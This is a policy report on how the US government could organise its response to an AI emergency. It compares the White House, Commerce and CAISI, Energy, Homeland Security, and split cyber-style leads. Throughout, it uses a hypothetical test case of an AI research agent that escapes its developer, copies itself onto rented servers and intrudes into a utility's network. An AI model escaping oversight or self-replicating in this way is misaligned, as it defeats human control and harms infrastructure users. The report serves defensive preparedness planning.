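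Curlee blames the weakened NSC for failures in the war with Iran. The United States began its air campaign on February 28, 2026, with no charter flights ready for Americans in the region, and the State Department did not urge them to leave until two days later. Adams-Smith, who served under Obama, makes a similar criticism. Both are former insiders who oppose the changes, and the war is weaker evidence than they suggest. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned Trump that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, so he had heard about at least one of the main risks when he went ahead. A bigger NSC staff might have planned the evacuation better, but it could not have made the President change his mind.

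Rubio's two jobs are a more immediate problem. Trump made him the permanent national security adviser in September 2026, while he remained Secretary of State (Martinez 2026, *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor*). Only Henry Kissinger had held both posts at once before. Adams-Smith argues that each is more than a full-time job, and that a Secretary of State can't be an honest broker in a dispute involving the State Department. In the test case, Rubio might have to chair a dispute between the State Department, which wanted time to consult the countries hosting the servers, and CISA, which wanted to act immediately.

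A deputy could take on some of the work, but that position has seen turnover too. *White House national security official to depart administration* (Slattery, 2026) reported in August that deputy national security adviser Andy Baker was leaving, the latest change in a wider shake-up.

Other crises would also compete for attention. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that national-security leaders rarely choose their own priorities. The September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each pulled a President away from other plans. This is a reason to give the job to a separate coordinator rather than to the national security adviser, who has to follow every crisis at once. Obama appointed Klain for much the same reason.

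### Powers and oversight

White House staff have no legal powers over companies. The national security adviser has no statutory authority, as the policy website PolicyRisk notes, and could not order a cloud provider to shut down a server. Supporters of a White House lead can answer that the President could tell a department to use its own powers. A Commerce or Homeland Security lead would have its own department's powers but would still have to ask other departments to use theirs. A White House lead's lack of statutory power therefore matters less, provided that some department has the power the President needs.

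Weak congressional oversight is a stronger objection. The Senate does not confirm the national security adviser, and White House advisers testify to Congress much less often than cabinet secretaries. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that trust between the White House and Congress on AI has broken down. Members of Congress might well suspect that the White House was exaggerating an emergency to gain control over AI companies, or playing one down to protect them.

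The choice of official would make some difference to accountability to Congress. A President could keep the lead close to the White House and still give it to a Senate-confirmed official, either the National Cyber Director or the Director of National Intelligence. The regular reports to Congress that CNAS recommends would also help. Congress could do little during the first weekend, whoever led, but it would need to find out afterwards who had made each decision.

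Putting an intelligence chief in charge also raises a concern about domestic power. When Congress set up the CIA in 1947, it barred the agency from police powers and any role in internal security. The test case would involve an American developer, American cloud companies and a local utility, and the rented servers might hold data belonging to people unconnected to the agent. Clayton could leave searches and investigations to the FBI and work with the utility through CISA, as a coordinator should. That division of duties would be much easier to trust if the task force published it before an emergency.

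Clayton's office has also been shrinking. On July 28, hours before the Senate voted on Clayton's nomination, the acting director announced that its staff had fallen by 30% (DiMolfetta, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, 2026). Earlier cuts had reached one of the office's main coordination functions (DiMolfetta, *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*, 2026). Clayton has been trying to reverse some of the losses and has asked some former staff to return (Political Wire, *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts*, 2026). Until they do, the office would have to borrow people for a large response.

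### The test case under a White House lead

The White House would be good at receiving the warning, as long as the developer knew how to reach it. The Situation Room is staffed on Friday evenings, and its staff can connect classified intelligence with the company's report. But a watch officer might not understand why an escaped AI research agent was urgent. The task force's planned reporting system could solve this if it put a technical specialist on call and passed serious reports straight to the Situation Room.

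Any White House lead would depend on NSA, CAISI and the developer to assess the model, but could get all three onto the same call within an hour or so. The lead could also ask the President to settle any dispute over what NSA may tell a company whose staff lack security clearances.

A White House lead would help most with stopping the agent. If the Defense Department refused to let the developer shut down a model that its forces used, a Commerce or Homeland Security official could only argue, while a White House coordinator could get a decision from the President that night. The President could also tell the Attorney General to seek any court orders the law allows, and could call the head of a cloud company. Most companies would probably cooperate, but if one refused, the White House would need a department with the legal power to compel it. Foreign governments would still be responsible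 for dealing with providers in their own countries.

The White House would add much less to protecting the utility. CISA and FEMA would not need the NSC to supervise them, and a nervous White House could easily slow their work by asking for constant updates. Its useful contribution would be to make sure an order to shut down the agent did not also interrupt the power supply.

The White House has the best platform for speaking to the public, and Rubio could call foreign ministers with the President's full authority. The White House would still need to choose one spokesperson and keep its facts consistent. Adams-Smith recalls that during the Iran war, officials gave conflicting answers about its strategy and aims. Conflicting answers about an escaped AI agent could lead a foreign government to cut off servers that investigators were still using to trace it.

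## The case for Commerce, Energy or a new department

Even with the President's backing, a White House coordinator would have to ask somebody else what the escaped agent could do. This is the first reason supporters give for having Commerce or Energy lead. If CISA wanted to cut the agent off from the utility's network immediately, that might be the right decision, or it might prompt the agent to copy itself faster. An official who doesn't understand the model couldn't tell which.

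A leader without technical expertise can rely on experts, as Ron Klain did during the Ebola epidemic. A department's technical knowledge is a stronger reason to put it in charge when the facts change too fast for experts to brief somebody else, or when very few people in government can interpret them. Both could easily happen if humans lost control of an AI system. If AI were driving AI research, most of the early response would be judging how fast the models were improving, because there would be no victims to help.

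Commerce has a small office whose staff test commercial AI models and deal with their developers, while Energy has large laboratories, classified computers and experience sending scientists to emergencies.

### What CAISI can offer

Commerce's claim rests on CAISI, which the administration renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. On May 5, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI can test these companies' models before and after release. By then, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models.

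Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that its staff can see capabilities the safeguards would hide. This experience would be useful in the test case, since an agent on rented servers may be running without some of its developer's safeguards. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security. In an emergency, its staff would know whom to call at the companies and in other departments.

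Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing and research. But companies in a hurry may call whoever they think can get a decision. When Amazon had safety concerns about Anthropic in June 2026, it contacted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

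The most detailed plan for giving Commerce a role in a crisis is FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. It proposes a much larger office called CAISI+. By law, the director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the President and the NSC, and could:

- put warnings about AI threats in the President's daily intelligence briefing;
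- call emergency meetings of the NSC's Deputies Committee or Principals Committee;
- contact the national security adviser directly;
- send out "Critical AI Threat Warnings" through the channels that the NSC uses for terrorism.

The power to call a meeting would fix a weakness, because the Secretary of Commerce doesn't have a regular seat on the NSC. The memo describes CAISI+ as coordinating the response to a crisis, but most of these powers are for assessing threats and warning people about them. Somebody else would still have to settle disputes between departments. The memo leaves open whether CAISI+ should have legal powers over companies, and recommends that the White House study which existing laws would help and where Congress might need to add to them.

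FAS estimates that CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would also need a computing facility that is cut off from outside networks and could withstand attacks by foreign governments. The facility could be fairly small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. The full plan would take more than 18 months.

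### A small office with little independence

The real CAISI is far smaller than that. Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’* puts its staff at roughly 30. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Britain's AI Security Institute, which does similar work, has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

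With thirty people, CAISI could staff three shifts of about ten, including managers and administrators, which is too few to do much around the clock. It has no operations center, and in May 2026 its work on emergencies was still at the planning stage. *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026), describes two planned projects, one on cyberattacks against AI systems and the other on harm from misuse or malfunction. An escaped agent would come under the second, but the slides' examples of malfunction are things like hallucinations and failures in critical infrastructure, and don't include a system escaping from its developer. Both projects would produce guidance for response teams outside CAISI.

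CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center still had no permanent director in November.

CAISI has also lost influence. The White House had it delete the May announcement a few days after publication, saying it would conflict with the coming executive order. Officials then told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and, according to Gold, to stop meeting with other agencies. An office under those restrictions could hardly coordinate a dozen agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that in June the administration told CAISI to pause public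 reports on its model reviews while the order was carried out. Trump's order gave Commerce only a consulting role.

The government's response to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June was an early trial of how useful CAISI's expertise is in a crisis. Commerce used export controls against the models, and Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days before Anthropic took it offline. Yet the tests apparently had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the President's advisers, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. So Commerce can have both the experts and the legal power without making the decision.

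In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce. A few weeks later, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics in that story feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others argued that the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

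The move would put the testers closer to the people making decisions, which would help in an emergency. But it weakens the case for Commerce in particular. If CAISI's senior staff already answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, a Commerce lead would have to borrow the department's own experts from the White House.

CAISI's technical work has continued. In late October, Scale AI published a benchmark for chemistry risks through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But CAISI's agreements with developers remain voluntary. A company that thinks CAISI might cause it trouble can stop cooperating, and no law requires it to follow CAISI's advice.

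Another objection is that Commerce exists to help American business. Its National AI Center connects AI companies with federal agencies that might buy from them (Smith, 2026, *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*). The Secretary might be slow to shut down a product that another part of the department was helping to sell. The export controls on Anthropic show that Commerce will sometimes act against a leading developer, but the President's advisers drove that decision, so it is weak evidence of what the department would do on its own.

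### Whether a civilian agency or the NSA should test models

Companies and officials have argued since the spring about whether CAISI or the NSA should run the government's tests. The outcome would affect who understands the model when an emergency starts.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law that would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. OpenAI published the plan on June 2, the day Trump signed the executive order. CAISI's director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member, and security agencies would lend CAISI people, data and classified computers. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

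OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Politico that CAISI already had the sophisticated testing this requires, and that the order left companies unsure how much scrutiny they would face from the NSA (reported in SiliconANGLE, 2026). More broadly, former White House AI adviser Dean Ball thinks a civilian agency should do the testing, mostly outside classified settings, to keep it from turning into a licensing regime (quoted in Zvi, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*).

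OpenAI is not neutral, since it is choosing its own examiner and would prefer one that can't stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's capacity, because an overloaded office would miss its deadlines. CAISI has about 30 staff, so it might miss many of them.

The NSA has some of the government's best hackers and already handles secrets. Its AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations, according to Horizon, though the two are also rivals. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency was taking a key role in the voluntary testing program, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Officials who favor CAISI told Gold that no other agency has the right staff for the work and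 that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate it.

Those rules could cause more trouble in an emergency than in ordinary testing. On Friday night the utility's engineers would need to know how the agent gets into networks and what might make it leave. Many of them would have no security clearance, so a classified report would not help them until someone produced a version they could read. The NSA, however, would be much better able than CAISI to find out whether a foreign government had helped the agent escape or taken a copy.

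A compromise would split the work. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* suggests that the Defense Department name federally funded research centers, which outside organizations run for the government, as independent assessors. NIST would publish criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA. This would add expertise without forcing the government to choose one agency, but officials would have another group to reach if an emergency happened outside working hours.

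The dispute was still unsettled in December 2026, at least in public. The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August, weeks after rogue agents broke into companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It had not published the document by September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The NSA and CAISI both have a role in the testing, but outsiders can't see exactly how they divide the work.

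### Energy's laboratories and nuclear teams

Energy would have far more people to draw on. Its 17 national laboratories employ over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the findings in the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill. The department also maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and uses classified computers instead of test explosions to check that they still work.

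Horizon notes that the laboratories' supercomputers were the first to host leading AI models in classified settings. The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, also have deep expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which would be very valuable if terrorists were using an AI system to build one. In mid-2025, when CAISI's future was in doubt, Kratsios named Energy as one place that could take over testing AI for those risks.

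Energy also has a long record of sending scientists into emergencies. In 1974 someone threatened to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston unless the government paid a ransom. The threat was a hoax, but officials had struggled to get experts and equipment to the city, so the government set up what is now the Nuclear Emergency Support Team. Many of its responders have ordinary jobs at the laboratories and take turns on call. They train together and keep their equipment ready to travel. In 1978 the team helped Canada search for radioactive debris after a Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, broke up over the Northwest Territories.

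An AI version of this team could be very useful. Its members might come from the laboratories, CAISI, the NSA and universities, and keep their skills current through their regular jobs. When a developer reported an escape, some of them could go to its offices and study the model there, so that the weights would not have to be sent over a network the agent might be monitoring. The developer would have to agree to this in advance, because negotiating access to such a valuable secret during an emergency could delay the response.

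The comparison does not extend to searching. Radiation detectors can find nuclear material from some distance away, but no similar instrument can find a copy of a model on a rented server. Responders would depend on cloud companies being willing to share their records.

The nuclear team is also a weak precedent for putting Energy in charge, because it usually supports another agency. In a nuclear terrorism case, the FBI leads the investigation and the team gives technical advice. An AI team could support Commerce or the White House in the same way. FAS takes this approach. Under its plan, CAISI+ would use Energy's laboratories for secure computing until its own facility is ready, and for extra capacity after that. The administration's plan gave NIST, not Energy, the job of working with industry on "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that response teams would take to an AI incident.

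Energy's relationship with AI developers is the bigger problem. The department has no role in Executive Order 14409, its partnerships under NSPM-11 are voluntary, and it has little legal authority over private AI firms. Its laboratories employ many computer scientists, but running weapons simulations on a supercomputer is different from tracking an AI agent through other people's networks. CAISI's much smaller staff have probably spent more time testing the kind of model that escaped.

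### Bills that would choose a home for AI safety

Congress could partly settle who leads, and several bills would make a particular department more likely to lead. Because PPD-44 favors the agency with the most statutory authority, a law on AI testing could also change who takes charge in an emergency.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to evaluate advanced AI systems. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require the Energy Secretary to set up an evaluation program within 90 days of enactment. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over material such as code, model weights and training data on request. Those that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Senator Hawley's office says in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation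 to Put Americans First* (2025) that developers would have to submit information before deploying a new system.

The duty to hand over material on request could matter a lot in the test case, because Energy would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill to examine the agent. However, a daily fine might not deter a very rich company over one weekend. The bill would provide no new money. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that the bill gives Energy no formal power to regulate developers, but that the reporting duty and the penalties would amount to regulation in practice.

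The senators introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. In June 2026, Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, still listed the referral as the latest action.

House members have mostly tried to strengthen CAISI where it is. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in the last week of June 2026, would write CAISI's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million. It also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST, either to another part of Commerce or into its own agency within the department. Some lawmakers have privately discussed moving it to Energy, Defense or State, according to Transformer. CAISI is supposed to coordinate federal agencies on AI risks, but no statute yet gives it that job. If Congress assigned it that job by law, Commerce would have a much better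 claim to lead the response to an AI emergency.

A broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million for CAISI and have it license the private organizations that audit AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted it but had not introduced it by July. Most Democrats objected to how far the draft would override state AI laws, so the sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

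Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A new department would have a cabinet secretary whose main job was AI. It would not have to promote the industry, as Commerce does, or look after nuclear weapons, as Energy does.

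A new department would also take years to work well. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 by combining parts of 22 agencies, and its Secretary's role was still unclear when Hurricane Katrina struck three years later. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would probably need to take staff from CAISI and the laboratories, which could leave the government less prepared during the move. Unless Congress transferred other departments' powers, the new Secretary would have the same trouble giving orders as any other lead.

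Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The test case under Commerce and under Energy

If Commerce led, the developer could probably warn the government easily. Its safety staff are likely to know someone at CAISI, and that person would understand at once why an escaped research agent was dangerous. But the warning might be missed if that one tester didn't check their phone on a Friday evening, so Commerce would need a duty officer and a direct line to the FBI, CISA and the White House.

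Commerce could contribute best by assessing the agent. CAISI might have tested an earlier version of the model, and its staff would know what to ask the developer for. But if the agent was only used internally, they might never have seen it. OpenAI's plan would help by having certified outside assessors regularly review how developers use and monitor powerful models internally. However, its proposed duty to report serious incidents covers only "deployed models", so a company might argue that an escaped internal agent didn't count.

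Commerce would have to leave most of the remaining work to other agencies. The FBI and the Justice Department would deal with cloud companies that refused to shut down servers, although Commerce might be able to use export controls to restrict some foreign access. CISA and FEMA would help the utility and its customers. Lutnick could speak to the public, while the State Department handled allies. CAISI could help with Britain, because it has an agreement with the country's AI Security Institute to share research and model testing. The two could exchange findings before their governments agreed on a statement.

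Coordinating all this would be a large job in itself. CAISI could hardly afford to repay FEMA for incident managers, so the money would have to come from elsewhere in the Commerce Department. CAISI's testers would also have to stay out of most meetings so that they could study the agent.

An Energy lead would be better prepared for the first night. The department keeps an emergency watch office open around the clock, and its staff are used to calling in scientists at short notice. However, a developer might not think to call the Energy Department about software unless told to. Once warned, the department could provide secure computers for examining the model's weights and hundreds of specialists to help. It would still want CAISI's testers involved, because they would know the developer and probably the model.

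Energy could also do more for the utility, as long as the utility supplied electricity. In 2015 Congress made the department responsible for cybersecurity in the energy sector, and its staff know the power companies well. They could advise operators on which systems were safe to disconnect while CISA helped remove the agent. Energy could do much less for a water utility.

Like Commerce, Energy would need the FBI and the Justice Department to deal with a cloud company that refused to cooperate, and the State Department to approach the countries hosting the foreign servers. The Energy Secretary would also have to be careful in public. Because the secretary is responsible for nuclear weapons, many viewers would assume that the agent had got into a nuclear plant if the secretary were the first official to appear on television.

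## The case for Homeland Security

Homeland Security would not need a new law or presidential order to take the lead. HSPD-5 already makes its Secretary, now Markwayne Mullin, the default coordinator once several agencies are substantially involved. If the White House had not picked anyone by Saturday morning, Mullin would have the strongest formal claim to lead.

Two of the department's agencies also do work similar to parts of this job. CISA defends civilian federal networks and advises the companies that run power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure, and it could itself lead the response to a digital emergency. FEMA coordinates many agencies after disasters. It could do the same while another agency led, so a President could use FEMA without putting Homeland Security in charge.

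### CISA as the lead for a digital emergency

The best argument for CISA is that it already knows the likely victims. According to Horizon, it coordinates risk assessments and security guidance across all 16 sectors the government classes as critical infrastructure. In the test case, officials would quickly want to know whether the agent had entered other utilities. CISA could start asking those utilities that night, while Commerce's model testers would hardly know whom to call.

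CISA also has some ties to AI developers. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative has an initiative to work with leading AI companies on cyber defense. Under the White House's June order, CISA helps local utilities get security tools, which can include the most capable AI models. A utility with one of these models might find the agent much faster than a few engineers could.

Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee to run CISA, told senators in November that the agency was "effectively the cybersecurity version of the 911 system", as Matishak (2026) reported in *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*. The comparison fits the utility's call for help well, but the developer would be reporting its own agent as the intruder, so whoever answered would need to understand AI models as well as networks.

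CISA now has far fewer people to answer such calls. It has lost more than 1,000 employees, a third of its workforce, since Trump returned to office, according to *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* (Matishak and Smalley, 2026). These figures imply that roughly 2,000 remain, still many times more than CAISI has. But CISA could spare only some of them in an AI emergency, because hackers would keep attacking federal networks. CISA can still run a coordination center, and it activated one to share information about threats before the November midterm elections. However, it had more time to prepare for the elections than it might have for an AI emergency.

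CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump's second term began in January 2025. Nick Andersen has been acting director since February 2026, and an earlier nominee withdrew after months of waiting. On November 9, Trump nominated LoSapio, the chief information security officer at the data company Palantir. Geller (2026) reported in *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* that LoSapio gave senators only general answers about how to rebuild the agency. LoSapio also denied that the Capitol was attacked on January 6, 2021. Senators from both parties then planned holds, which can delay a vote, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, which may hurt LoSapio's chances.

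An acting director can send staff to a utility as well as a permanent one can, and Mullin would lead the response under HSPD-5 anyway. The vacancy probably harms preparation more than response, because a plan for dealing with escaped AI agents would be a new program. Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under Obama, said that acting leaders there are in no position to start new programs (Frank 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*).

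CISA may also lack the President's trust. Matishak reports that Trump has been angry with the agency for helping to debunk false claims that the 2020 election was rigged. He still gave it several AI policy jobs in June, but press reports on the Super Intelligence Force did not list Mullin among its leaders or members. If Mullin could not get Trump to settle disputes between departments, other secretaries would have little reason to defer to him.

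Finally, CISA doesn't test frontier models. CAISI and the NSA do most of that work. Supporters can reply that CISA could borrow those agencies' experts, as a White House lead would, but that only works if someone realizes early enough that the experts are needed. If the utility called CISA before the developer did, CISA's staff might treat the agent as an ordinary hacker, remove it from the network and leave while copies kept running elsewhere.

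### FEMA as coordinator for another agency

FEMA has much more experience coordinating emergency responses. The Congressional Research Service reports that FEMA deployed to eleven incidents outside the Stafford Act in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 it was also helping with 84 declared disasters and emergencies. By law, its administrator is the President's principal adviser on emergency management. The President can also add the administrator to the cabinet during a disaster, including a man-made one, which would make it easier for the administrator to deal with other departments' secretaries.

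The response to unaccompanied children at the southwest border in 2021 is a good example of FEMA working under another agency's lead. The Department of Health and Human Services was responsible for sheltering the children but needed more space. On March 13 the Secretary of Homeland Security told FEMA to help for 90 days. FEMA sent about 100 people, who worked alongside the health department's team to determine how many beds it needed. They looked for sites, oversaw construction, provided supplies and helped manage the shelters, which housed about 27,000 children. Homeland Security also set up a small group in which FEMA, the health department and two immigration agencies could share information about moving the children. When FEMA's administrator testified to the House later that year, only seven FEMA staff were still working on the response, and the health department was reimbursing FEMA.

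FEMA did similar work after the East Palestine derailment in 2023. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) led that response because the train was carrying hazardous materials. The EPA tested the air and worked with its state counterpart, while FEMA sent a senior official and a regional incident management team to coordinate with the governor and the village's emergency operations center. FEMA staff also went door to door to check on families, and a recovery coordinator assessed residents' long-term needs.

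The government could divide the work the same way in an AI emergency. CAISI and the NSA could study the agent while FEMA tracked each agency's tasks, found workspace for visiting experts and wrote the incident reports expected under PPD-44. FEMA has also planned for emergencies that start abroad. In 2014 it led health, border, aid and defense agencies in planning for the possibility that Ebola would reach Mexico or Central America and spread into the United States.

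This record is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that FEMA would do well with an escaped agent. The Congressional Research Service describes what FEMA did but doesn't measure how much difference it made. Also, FEMA's staff could visit the shelters and the families, whereas much of an AI response would consist of examining server records. The case studies end in December 2024, before the recent cuts.

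### FEMA's staff and its uncertain future

FEMA's staff fell 22% between January 2025 and June 2026, to 20,300, according to Frank. The Government Accountability Office warned in August that the agency was in danger of "critically low staffing levels". When the 2025 hurricane season began, only 12% of FEMA's incident management workforce was available for new disasters. By August 2026 the agency was managing more than 1,000 open disasters, according to Sobhani, Patton and Mertyris (2026), in *Senate Confirms Cameron Hamilton as FEMA Administrator*. FEMA can scale back its help outside the Stafford Act to protect its statutory work, so an AI emergency during a bad hurricane might get only a few of its people.

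Homeland Security has also assigned FEMA staff to immigration work. The House Transportation Committee Democrats found that FEMA's national incident management team went to the border agency's headquarters to help plan immigration raids. A lead agency in an AI emergency would want to borrow that kind of team. The committee's Democrats oppose the administration, but the Congressional Research Service also records that the department lent FEMA staff to help hire immigration officers in 2025.

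FEMA is in a better position than it was a year ago. Its last acting administrator restarted hiring and training, and in August the Senate confirmed Cameron Hamilton as its first permanent administrator of Trump's second term. Hamilton had briefly led FEMA in 2025 and lost the job after publicly opposing its elimination, according to Aoun Angueira (2026) in *Senate confirms Hamilton to lead FEMA*. Hersher (2026) reported in *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* that David Richardson, who also led the agency in 2025 and worked to eliminate it, now says the administration has given up on that goal.

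FEMA's future role is less settled. In May 2026, a Trump-appointed review council recommended paying disaster aid faster and limiting it to the most damaging storms, floods and wildfires. *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* (Gardner, 2026) reports that Hamilton issued a memo in September redefining emergency management as coordinating emergency services to keep people and property safe and essential work going. The memo can't change Congress's definition, which also covers preparing for and recovering from man-made disasters.

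In *Last Chance*, a November opinion article, Richardson writes that a leaked FEMA memo goes further and calls for winding down routine disaster assistance within six months. Richardson doubts that this will happen. If it did, FEMA might have more people free for rare national emergencies. But the agency might also become much smaller and have nobody to lend, and helping another agency outside the Stafford Act would be one of the easier jobs to drop.

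### Managing the consequences and stopping the source

Managing the consequences of an emergency means helping the people and organizations it harms, while stopping the source means ending whatever is causing the harm. In the test case, Homeland Security is much better prepared to help the utility and its customers than to stop the escaped agent.

The government used to assign these jobs to different leads. During the 2001 anthrax attacks, the federal plan for terrorist incidents put the Justice Department in charge of "crisis management", with the FBI managing the scene. FEMA was in charge of "consequence management", which included emergency planning and disaster assistance. President Bush later told departments in HSPD-5 to treat the two as a single function.

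Bush's approach has an advantage in an AI emergency, because a decision about protecting the victims could also affect efforts to deal with the source. If CISA disconnected the utility's network, it might protect customers but destroy evidence that the FBI needed to trace the agent's other copies. A single lead could weigh both effects before deciding whether to disconnect it.

Homeland Security has led the response to an emergency that it relied on a private company to stop. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling unit exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, the Secretary put Admiral Thad Allen, the head of the Coast Guard, in charge of the national response. The Coast Guard, which is part of Homeland Security, oversaw the cleanup while the oil company BP worked on closing the well, which the government didn't have the equipment to do. FEMA lent experienced press officers and staff to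 answer questions from local businesses and community groups.

An AI developer could play the role BP did, since it would know the most about its agent. But the Coast Guard had statutory authority to give BP orders, and no statute clearly gives Homeland Security similar power over an AI developer. The oil spill also came from a single well, which leaked more than 200 million gallons before BP capped it in July. An AI agent could copy itself and enter three more utilities while CISA was still helping the first.

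The case for Homeland Security depends heavily on the kind of emergency. If terrorists used AI to attack the power grid, most of the urgent work would be restoring power and helping people without it, so the department would be a natural choice to lead. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, there might be nobody to rescue. If a company's AI agents were improving its models faster than its staff could secure them, CISA and FEMA would have little to do until there was damage to deal with.

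### The test case under Homeland Security

In the test case, Homeland Security might hear from the utility before it hears from the developer. The utility's security staff probably know someone at CISA, while the developer has closer ties to CAISI and may use the reporting system that Emil Michael is building. CISA could then spend hours on the break-in without knowing what caused it. The Super Intelligence Force could prevent this by passing every report of an escaped agent to CISA immediately, at any hour.

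Mullin would need CAISI, the NSA and the developer to assess the agent. CISA could add evidence from the utility, such as which files the agent had opened and whether it had reached the equipment that controls the service. That evidence would help officials judge whether the agent was trying to cause damage or only to get computing power.

To help stop the agent, CISA could publish technical signs of its presence so cloud companies and other utilities could check their own systems. If a cloud company refused to shut down a server, Mullin would depend on the FBI and the Justice Department, as Commerce or Energy would. He could not order the Attorney General to act faster.

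Homeland Security would be most effective at protecting the utility. CISA would help the engineers remove the agent and would warn operators in other sectors. If it were an electric utility and the power failed, FEMA could help the state get generators to hospitals.

A blackout might also change which rules applied. The governor could ask for an emergency declaration, and if Trump agreed, FEMA could give other agencies paid assignments under the Stafford Act. Those assignments would probably cover relief for people without power rather than a search for copies on foreign servers. PPD-44 doesn't apply to Stafford Act operations, so FEMA could run the relief effort under one set of rules while a different agency led the search under another. With Mullin in charge of both, at least one person would be able to notice when the two efforts interfered with each other.

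FEMA could also help the government speak to the public through a single spokesperson. After TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, President Clinton made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, the only agency that could speak to the victims' families. He told FEMA to support it. With FEMA's help, the board provided translators and held two briefings a day, which replaced separate press conferences by city, state and federal officials. FEMA could give the same support to a spokesperson in an AI emergency, although CAISI and the developer would have to supply the facts. The State Department would still have to call the governments of the countries hosting the servers.

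## The case for several leads, as in cyber incidents

Each candidate so far could do part of the job well. Homeland Security could help the utility, Commerce could study the agent, and the White House could settle disputes. In serious hacking incidents, the government gives different agencies the lead on different parts of the response, and an AI emergency could work the same way. Some of this system would apply in the test case anyway, because the agent has broken into a utility's network.

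### Three leads for three kinds of work

President Obama set up the system in July 2016 with PPD-41, the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). It assigns lead agencies for "significant" cyber incidents, which are those likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, civil liberties, public confidence, or public health and safety. Agencies do three kinds of work at the same time:

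- Threat response deals with the attacker. The Justice Department leads it through the FBI and an investigative task force. They collect evidence, work out who is responsible, look for more victims and find ways to disrupt the attack.
- Asset response deals with the victims' systems. Homeland Security leads it, now through CISA, which Congress created two years after the directive. Its staff help victims limit the damage and look for other organizations with the same weakness.
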